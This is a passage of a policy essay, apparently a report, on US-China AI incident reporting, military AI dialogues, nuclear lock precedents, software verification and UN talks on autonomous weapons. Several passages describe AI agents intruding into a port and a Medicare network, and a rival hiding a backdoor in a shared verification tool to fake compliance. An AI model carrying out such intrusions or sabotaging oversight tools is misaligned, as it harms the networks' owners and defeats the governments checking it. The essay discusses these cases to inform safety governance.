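A message with checkable details can still be falsely reassuring, because a spy may give up access it no longer needs. If governments often sent false reassurances, the 10% in the example would rise and the messages would lose their value. The receiving side should use a message to decide what to check next, and should continue its own investigation even after a friendly explanation.

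### Why companies have to report first

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now, because the work will take time and AI is advancing quickly.

They are right that officials can agree on a form, choose contacts and test the connection while their legislatures or regulators write the reporting rules. But until those rules exist, the governments should not promise each other prompt warnings. As the port example shows, a company with no duty to report may spend days consulting its lawyers, and its silence would count against Washington.

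A duty to report would not be enough either. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion and another 30 to notify Australia. Requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have shortened the second delay by about 29 days but left the first unchanged. A useful law would therefore also require companies to monitor their agents, keep records the agents cannot alter and have someone available at night who can stop them.

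Ruhl proposed that the United States and China notify each other of major training runs, much as American companies then had to notify their own government under an order Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Washington could still pass on what companies choose to disclose, but it can't reliably promise Beijing information that it has no right to demand from them.

Both countries have arrangements they can build on. CAISI has testing agreements with major American developers, and the US government has directed it to write standards for responding to AI incidents. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These arrangements don't by themselves guarantee that a company will pick up the phone in the first hour of an incident. Xiao calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap": companies and researchers hold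 most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

### What an honest warning gives away

If the agent entered the port through a software flaw that nobody else knew about, a full explanation would give China a way into every other computer with the same flaw, including American ones, so Washington would have reason to leave the flaw out. The port could still use the addresses and account names to remove the intruder, and the company could report the flaw to the software's maker so that everyone gets a fix. Until the fix arrived, the port would remain exposed to other intruders.

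A rival could also learn from a series of warnings which models are good at hacking and which companies supervise them badly. According to EconoTimes, Chan thinks the two governments might begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. That may be realistic, but the least sensitive details are often the least useful for proving that an intrusion was an accident. The sender could at least confirm the evidence that the victim already has in its own records.

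Fear of blame also discourages governments from warning each other. A Chinese spokesman could read an American warning aloud at a press conference, and a port that lost a day's business could use it in a lawsuit. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping attribution out of the channel. This works if a company discovers a dangerous program and warns both governments without saying who made it. It works less well after an accident, because a government that reports "our agent entered your port" has already made the most important attribution.

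The governments could agree to keep messages confidential for a fixed period and not to treat them as admissions of legal liability. Neither government could fully guarantee this, since a political leader might find an embarrassing message too useful to keep secret. But a government that exposed an honest warning would probably receive fewer of them in later incidents, and it would have to weigh that loss.

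### Chips and trade officials

Export controls dominated the conversation in Geneva, and Bessent kept them out of his proposal in New York. But on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI dialogue, so he is asking China for candour about AI accidents after his own department helped restrict its access to AI hardware.

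The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

The restrictions could discourage full reporting through the channel. A Chinese company reporting an accident might have to identify the servers running its model. If those servers contained chips it was not supposed to use, the report would also be evidence of a violation. The company might then hide the accident from its own government, or Beijing might remove the details that would make its warning believable. The two governments could agree that an alert need not identify hardware, but American officials might be reluctant to ignore an obvious breach.

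Xiao thinks Washington should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. From an American point of view, this would let Beijing delay a restriction by scheduling another meeting. Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part. They reply that neither side can bargain much over a channel that both believe they need, and they see signs that Washington and Beijing are becoming similarly worried about AI.

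The November restrictions have not ended contact. Trump and Xi still met, and on 24 November Beijing extended a pause in its own controls on mineral exports, though it left open the possibility of retaliation. The governments can therefore sometimes work around export controls. It would be a better test of this if an American agent disrupted a Chinese network in the same week as a new chip restriction.

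Running the dialogue through trade officials increases the temptation to bargain, but it also has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents, and their trade talks have kept producing meetings even when the two countries were exchanging threats. They could negotiate the terms and then leave the daily work to people who understand AI incidents. China already has suitable diplomats, since the head of arms control at its foreign ministry co-chaired the country's AI dialogue with Britain.

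### Military incidents outside the channel

The September text does not exclude military accidents, but it contains no statement that either military will take part. According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's "SI models", which fits a commercial AI agent better than a patrol boat. The two militaries discuss encounters at sea in their own talks. China's defence ministry did not mention AI in its account of the November round, as reported in Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

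The researchers disagree about how far to include the military. Ruhl would cover both civilian and military systems, and one of his examples is an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Godek and Elmgren would include military subgroups but would handle accidents in the physical world through existing defence channels. Elmgren and Koh would keep the notification channel in civilian agencies because Beijing has repeatedly cut military contacts during political disputes.

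That last argument is strong for accidents like the one at the port, but weaker when nobody knows yet whether an AI agent belongs to a company or an army, or when a company's agent enters a military network. A civilian officer in Beijing could receive an accurate explanation within an hour and still have no quick way to reach the commander preparing a response. The defence lines might reach that commander, but Chinese officers have often not answered calls on them.

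A diplomat directs the American nuclear risk centre, and a senior military officer is the deputy. In their sketch of an AI centre, Elmgren and Koh give the deputy's post to someone from CAISI. As a compromise based on the nuclear centre, they could add a military officer to forward urgent messages without moving the channel into a defence ministry. The officer would need authority to wake a commander at night, and Beijing would have to appoint someone with the same authority.

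## Technical coordination: nuclear locks, shared vocabulary and safety testing

States use incident channels to warn each other after something has gone wrong. Engineers from rival states could also help each other make accidents less likely, but the knowledge they share may make a rival's weapons more effective as well as safer. The United States faced this problem in the early 1960s, when it had to decide how much to tell the Soviet Union about a lock it had developed for nuclear weapons.

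### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Before PALs, the United States relied largely on guards to secure its warheads in Europe, even those meant for allied aircraft.

Officers called the requirement that a nuclear weapon always work when the president orders it, and never otherwise, "always/never". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American services, worried more that a weapon would fail when ordered. They argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough.

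A committee of Congress disagreed. After reading its report, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the NATO allies, and the Sandia weapons laboratory rushed to develop an electromechanical lock. The lock was first called a "prescribed action link", but "prescribed" was changed to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive and seemed more likely to appease the military. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units.

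The United States also benefited from locks on Soviet weapons, because they could prevent a Soviet officer from firing a missile at Americans without orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American lock in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States shared the basic designs with Moscow, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. American law restricted the sharing of warhead designs, but Soviet engineers could use the idea without seeing those designs or American codes.

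What the disclosure achieved is less clear. Soviet forces later had their own locks, but Soviet leaders tightly controlled their officers and had good reasons to want locks whatever the Americans did.

The United States was less willing to help with later requests. In the 1990s China asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001, according to American press reports, the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but no locks. Pakistani officers still suspected that the Americans wanted to find the weapons and, if necessary, disable them.

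By then the locks had changed. Some newer ones encrypt settings that the warhead needs to detonate, and some can wreck the warhead without a nuclear explosion if anyone tampers with it. An engineer can hardly explain such a lock without explaining how the warhead works. The early disclosure was possible because the lock was still a separate part, and that matters when people cite the disclosure as a model for AI.

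### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

The best-documented technical exchange on military AI between Americans and Chinese is the Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, these covered the data AI weapons use and the targets they should never attack. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* presents the dialogue as a step towards a code of conduct. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, is one of the dialogue's sponsors.

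Participants distinguish between governance, which prevents crises, and preparedness, which limits the harm when a crisis happens. A rule that an uncrewed boat must stop when it loses its communications link would be governance. A drill in which two navies practise what to tell each other after a boat has rammed a ship would be preparedness. Preparedness requires less of rivals, because neither navy has to change its boats or explain how they work, but it does not protect the ship's sailors from the collision.

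Governance is harder to negotiate, so the order in which issues are taken up matters. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson ranks the events that could start a crisis, and the responses to them, by their priority for governance and by whether Washington and Beijing might agree on them. In a reply under the same title, Xiao (2025) praises the ranking but warns that strategic rivalry gets in the way of genuine dialogue.

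### One weapon, two definitions

The American and Chinese teams found that they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms, so they wrote parallel glossaries, one from each side, as Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. China Daily calls the result, published in August 2024, a "shared glossary", which suggests more agreement than there was. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the point was to understand "why we define things differently". Xiao and colleagues count three terminology reports from each side so far.

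The term "lethal autonomous weapon" shows why shared definitions are necessary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts around 2020. He recalls in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that the two sides talked past each other about such weapons until they wrote down their definitions. Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform". A platform usually means the vehicle, while a system can also include its software, communications links and operators. If two navies promised to test every "platform", one might check the hull and engine but not the targeting software.

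DefenseScoop does not name that dialogue's organisers. It dates the group's interest in AI to about 2018, a year before the Brookings-Tsinghua talks began, so this may not be the Brookings-Tsinghua group.

The two governments' official definitions are even further apart. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can teach itself abilities beyond what people expect.

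A drone that hunts for radars on its own but obeys a recall order would be autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese one. If the two countries agreed to notify each other of every autonomous weapon near Taiwan, the Americans would expect notice of such drones, but the Chinese would not think they had to give it. Washington would then accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement, even though Beijing thought it was complying.

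A shared glossary can reveal differences in how governments define terms before they sign an agreement, but it can't settle them all, because some are deliberate. A government that defines autonomous weapons very narrowly can support restrictions on them while giving up almost nothing it plans to build.

### Did officials listen?

An anonymous participant in the dialogue that met in Thailand in May 2024, apparently a former senior US official, made the strongest claim for the influence of Track 2 talks. The participant told DefenseScoop that without such talks, AI probably would not have been among the results of the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides first had to become comfortable recommending it to their leaders.

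This is plausible, but it comes from someone who has an interest in showing that the talks mattered. The article has better evidence that the American team had access to officials. The team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also briefed old colleagues informally, "over a beer". The participant could only hope that the Chinese side did the same.

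The public evidence for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is even thinner. In Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American organisers say that the two teams will support both governments, which is an aim rather than a result. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons is not clearly a result of the dialogue either, because Washington had already made a similar promise with Britain and France, so American negotiators did not need scholars to supply the idea.

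Some evidence points the other way. The Chinese military twice refused to discuss AI risks with the Pentagon. After more than four years of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly still dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. In an early essay on AI safety between great powers, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that no single US government office seemed to keep track of such dialogues, so American officials might not know what the experts had learned.

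Track 2 contacts have influenced events at least once. In 2020 they helped American officials learn that the Chinese military feared an attack, which led to General Milley's reassuring call. Officials can act at once on a warning about intentions like that one, but a ministry must first adopt testing guidelines, and there is no public evidence that either defence ministry has done so.

The talks may still have changed the participants' minds. In one exercise, a weapon owned by one of two imaginary countries, Blue-Land and Green-Land, killed the other's pilot, and the owner tried to show that an algorithm was at fault. The participants quickly concluded that nobody would believe this unless the owner had already done a great deal of work on safety and openness. The anonymous participant thinks the exercise showed the Chinese side that general principles were not enough.

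### What engineers could exchange

That work could draw on several kinds of information, and some would be much riskier to share than others:

| What the two sides exchange | What a rival learns | Whether it improves weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | How the other side classifies its systems and what worries it | Hardly at all |
| Test procedures | Which conditions the other side checks, and which it may have missed | Yes, if the rival's own tests are worse |
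| Failure categories | Which kinds of fault the other side takes seriously | A little, as a checklist |
| Incident data | How a particular system fails, which an enemy could exploit | Yes, for anyone with similar software |
| Methods for human intervention | How operators stop a system, and perhaps how to prevent them | Less, since most of them interrupt or slow the weapon |

The risk of sharing information depends on its level of detail as much as on its kind. A navy could report that it had three failures in the category "sensor fault" last year without much risk. If it reported that "the camera loses small boats when the sun is low", it would be sharing incident data that an enemy could use to decide when to attack. The navy could reduce the danger by waiting until it had repaired the fault on every boat, but the report would then come too late to help a rival with the same fault.

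Test procedures are a more promising subject because much of the knowledge is already public. For example, two navies could agree on how many trials a system must pass. As in the Patriot example, a system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p must run enough trials to bring that probability down to 5%:

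n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show that a boat misidentifies ships less than once in 10,000 encounters, a navy would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. With only 300 such trials, it could rule out only failure rates above 1%. Sharing this calculation would reveal nothing secret to a rival. The list of conditions to test, such as rain, crowded shipping lanes and jamming, is more valuable, because 30,000 trials in calm weather prove little about how the boat would perform in a storm. A good list would also help a careless navy build a better boat.

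The two sides would also have to agree on the standard. The anonymous participant recalls a Chinese official proposing a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25% risk of an accident, he asked in reply whether that meant one dead American. He may have been joking, but even a serious proposal would have meant little, because nobody had said whether the percentage applied to each shot, each mission or each year.

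The group in Thailand also worked on standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators lead an inquiry into its military, so the proposed standards were meant to give each side some confidence that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. This could work without either side handing over logs, but each would have to trust what the other's investigators reported.

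Methods for human intervention are the closest match to the early nuclear lock. A navy could say that its boats stop within 30 seconds of a command, or after two minutes without contact from their operators. It would not have to reveal the radio frequency or the code. But an enemy could learn from the two-minute limit how long to jam the link, so the navy might prefer to describe the function and keep the number secret.

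Analysts disagree somewhat about where to begin. CSET would start with definitions, move on to testing practices and later explore measures such as fail-safe mechanisms. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, would start outside the military, with shared ways to classify and assess risks that cross borders. The planned government exchange on testing advanced models seems closer to Sun's approach. But civilian and military work overlap, since Fujimoto and Benz point out that defence contractors already work with the leading AI companies. Better methods for testing commercial models may soon improve the testing of military ones too.

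### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic ranking of the areas of AI safety research that rivals could work on together. They ask whether cooperation in each area could advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide, or help a rival catch up or pull ahead. They also ask whether it could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

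They then rate four areas:

| Area | Advances AI abilities worldwide | Helps a rival's abilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (tests of what a system can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
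| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They conclude that it is easier to cooperate on protocols and verification methods than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they don't rule out the last two. Protocols include a common definition of an "AI incident" and rules on who reports what to whom, both of which an incident channel would need anyway.

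Evaluations rank lower partly because a test of a dangerous ability has to draw that ability out. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. An examiner can use that instruction to find out the most a model can do, but anyone who wants a more capable model can use it too. Developers have since built the technique into some models. A rival could also use a good test for a dangerous ability as a target when developing that ability.

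The ratings are the judgements of 22 authors who all work at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might rate the same areas differently. It might worry more about standards that American companies wrote, much as Bucknall and colleagues describe China using some international standards to its own advantage, though they consider such abuse the exception. Bucknall and colleagues also rate only the risks and leave the benefits for later work. This favours protocols, which are safe largely because they write down what everyone already knows and so teach nobody anything new.

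The ratings also cover AI in general, and would probably be worse for weapons. Developing a way to verify a data centre might expose its security systems, and developing one for a targeting program might expose the program itself. Since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, but academic cooperation is a poor guide here too, because a university can publish a safety method much more freely than a navy can.

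### Safer weapons, fielded sooner

The main objection to all of this is that safety help could speed up deployment. CSET accepts that cooperation could reduce accidents and miscalculation, but warns that it could also make a competitor's systems more reliable and so quicker to field. If better testing halves a navy's accidents per mission, and the navy then feels confident enough to send out its boats three times as often, total accidents rise by half.

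How likely this is depends on whether safety concerns are holding a military back. Hegseth's AI strategy accepted the risks of imperfect alignment in order to move faster. A government that thinks this way will field a system whether or not it is ready, so better testing would make each mission safer without adding many more missions. A cautious force would be more likely to expand its use of a system after better testing. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, American commanders stopped letting the batteries fire on their own, and a convincing repair would have been a good reason to allow it again.

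The other drawback is that a drone which no longer mistakes fishing boats for warships is not only safer in peacetime but also deadlier in war. An American admiral might reasonably want Chinese drones to be reliable except during an invasion of Taiwan, but no test procedure can achieve that.

Nuclear locks largely avoided this second drawback. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate, and the Joint Chiefs had feared that locks would make weapons less ready.

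Locks may have made it easier for the United States to deploy more nuclear weapons in Europe. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies because they were not secure enough. His 1962 memorandum then ordered locks both for weapons already in NATO commands and for those still "to be dispersed", so he evidently expected deliveries to go on. The American stockpile in Europe grew to roughly 7,000 weapons by the late 1960s. NATO's war plans explain much of that growth, but the locks had removed one objection to it. There is no comparable evidence that locks led Moscow to deploy more weapons.

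The case therefore supports sharing safety measures that restrain a weapon without improving how it fights. These include stop commands, rules for what a weapon does when it loses its communications link, and a requirement that a person approve each shot. Better target recognition doesn't qualify because it also makes a weapon fight better, even though it might prevent more accidents than all of these measures combined. A government might still share target-recognition methods that are already public, or share methods for use on civilian ships and aircraft, where it would give up less of a wartime advantage.

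Any such compromise would leave some accidents uncovered. The Tornado's crew died partly because Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were too broad, and a rival that explained how to narrow them would have made Patriot a better weapon.

### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Arms inspectors have usually had physical objects to examine. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, without opening the missile. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test, because no measurement can yet reveal a harmful behaviour before it happens.

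Access is the first difficulty because inspecting a targeting program, unlike counting missiles, could let an inspector copy the weapon's most valuable part. Even full access might not be enough, since researchers cannot reliably predict from the billions of numbers in a modern AI model how it will behave in untested situations. Fujimoto and Benz consider the methods for interpreting such models too immature to produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

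Engineers have used formal verification for decades to prove mathematically that conventional software meets a written specification. Bucknall and colleagues call the existing methods inadequate for language models and for complex autonomous agents that interact with people. It would also be hard to write a specification that rules out starting a war by accident.

A navy could also install different software once the inspectors had left, just as a government could in a nuclear command post.

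Limited checks could still establish some useful facts, such as whether a boat was running the software that its navy had tested. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. Before a deployment, the navy would give its rival the string for the tested version. After an accident, an engineer whom both sides trusted would calculate the string from the boat's computer and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had changed the program, without revealing the program to the rival. However, a match would not show that the tests were any good, and a dishonest navy could have hidden a second computer on board.

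The rival's officers could also watch trials, choosing when a boat loses its link and seeing whether it stops. By the earlier formula, 20 successful trials would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. That is enough to expose a missing stop function, but not one that fails once in a thousand times. The boat might also stop more reliably when foreign officers were watching.

Rivals have worked on such methods together before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped their governments make progress on limiting tests. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. Engineers could similarly design a tool for checking AI that answers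 one agreed question and records nothing else.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival that helps build such a tool could hide a flaw in it and later fake compliance. They suggest developing it in the open and paying people who find flaws. This would be easier for a tool that compares hashes than for one that plugs into a weapon, because a military would not want the public studying the connection.

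The most convincing check may be on the hardware. A navy could connect a boat's computer to its gun through a switch that closes only when a human operator sends a signal. Inspectors could trace the wiring without seeing the targeting software, and the switch would not improve the gun's aim. The inspectors would need to check that the computer could not produce the signal itself, which might mean examining the radio as well. The navy could still bypass the switch after the inspectors left, but it would have to send mechanics to every boat, and the next inspection might find their work.

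## Multilateral efforts at the UN and among willing states

A rule requiring a person to send a signal before a boat's gun can fire would protect more sailors if every navy adopted it. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years writing an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

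### One objection is enough

States extend the convention by adding protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. In 1995 members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used. That protocol has 111 parties, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the newest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

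The 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal or a procedural decision. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure that November unless the meeting restricted observers, so the members held their annual meeting informally.

Under this rule, the talks have advanced slowly, through small changes in wording. In 2021 members told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The speaker in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands) called this "a carefully crafted formula" because it let supporters and opponents of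 a treaty work on the same text.

The experts adopted their elements in September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of use, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility for a weapon's use to a machine.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text during the talks. The experts removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the legal basis from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

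These cuts matter for accidents between rivals. A foreign captain wants above all to predict what an uncrewed boat will do, and its makers decide much of that when they design it. Humanitarian law is also of little help when a boat rams a destroyer in peacetime. The Geneva talks deal mainly with whom a weapon may attack in a war, and much less with how a faulty weapon could start one. But some rules would help with both problems, such as a limit on where a weapon may operate or a requirement that its operators can stop it.

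### Three timetables and a compromise

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, members had several proposals for the experts' next task:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peruvian committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
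| The mandate members agreed | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They thought members should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating a protocol, instead of repeating the same discussion.

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A protocol can take years to come into force, but a duty to keep the ability to stop a weapon does not go out of date with each software version, and a government can abandon a non-binding text as easily as it can revise it.

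Russia also prefers voluntary guidelines and would rather hold open-ended discussions than negotiate, according to Løvold. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel, but not China, as the main states blocking a binding result. Advocacy groups blamed Russia most for that week's obstruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries, however, wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

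The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that members now had a mandate "to elaborate within two years", according to Anews. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". ABC Color nevertheless described the result as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

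The experts' mandate is a small but real step beyond that of 2021, under which they were to elaborate "possible measures". They are now to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The 2026 agreement did not require opponents of binding rules to change their position. The experts must adopt their report by consensus, and any protocol would then need the consent of every member, so these governments can object at either point in 2028. By agreeing in 2026, they gave up very little and avoided blame for ending the talks. Supporters of a treaty also benefit, because a finished draft would be useful to them even if they had to take it to another forum.

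The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, so it could not formally review how the convention was working. Nakamitsu still called the mandate a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

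### A majority in New York

The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

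The vote is a less clear demand for a treaty than campaigners suggest, because "an instrument" could be voluntary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had expressed support for negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55% of its membership. That group has grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states behind a joint call for negotiations in September 2025. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number passed 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, when a group of African states joined.

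Opposition has hardened too. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 passed by 166 votes to three, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. That resolution set up a meeting in New York. A year later the Assembly asked the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for negotiations. The United States and Israel moved into opposition as the requests became more demanding, so their shift does not reflect a change of policy alone.

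States blocked by a veto in one forum can turn to another. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days with more than 150 votes in favour. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The case is campaigners' best precedent because it shows that a major power can later join a treaty adopted without its support.

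The landmine ban shows a risk of writing a treaty that major powers don't join. Its supporters negotiated it outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never accepted it.

Japan has a similar worry about autonomous weapons. In a 2024 opinion to the UN, its government preferred "effective" rules to legally binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. How much Japan would lose depends on what the protocol banned. It would lose little by giving up weapons that their own operators can't predict, even if other states kept them.

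Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of its officials accusing some states of "weaponizing" consensus. The consensus rule produces weak texts and lets the most reluctant member protect what it is already doing. But the ban on blinding lasers passed under the same rule. Few armies had invested much in those lasers, whereas several major powers are building their plans around autonomous weapons. A majority vote would avoid the need for consensus, but those powers would still decide whether to join.

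### The American declaration and Directive 3000.09

The United States once led its own effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it published in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their service life, train staff against automation bias, and put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses. They also promise to maintain the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China, Russia and India had not.

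The declaration took much from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon may select targets without a person approving each shot, though many people think the directive requires such approval. The weapon must first pass realistic tests, and it must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions.

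The deputy defense secretary can waive the required review by senior officials in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. Patriot does roughly this in automatic mode, so one of the best-documented examples of misplaced trust in a weapon involves a kind of system that the directive can exempt from review.

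The directive is department policy and not law, so the team Hegseth set up to remove barriers could in principle waive it.

A later administration can also ignore the declaration without formally withdrawing, since it was never binding. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, writes that the Trump administration has "torpedoed" the international efforts that Biden's officials led. The administration's vote against the October resolution fits that description, though not entirely its November paper in Geneva, in which it accepted that states should write common guidance as long as the guidance stayed voluntary and they had until 2029 to produce a first version.

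### The REAIM summits

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits for governments, companies and researchers, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States and China joined a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more practical "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Pearson notes that neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026. According to press reports, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

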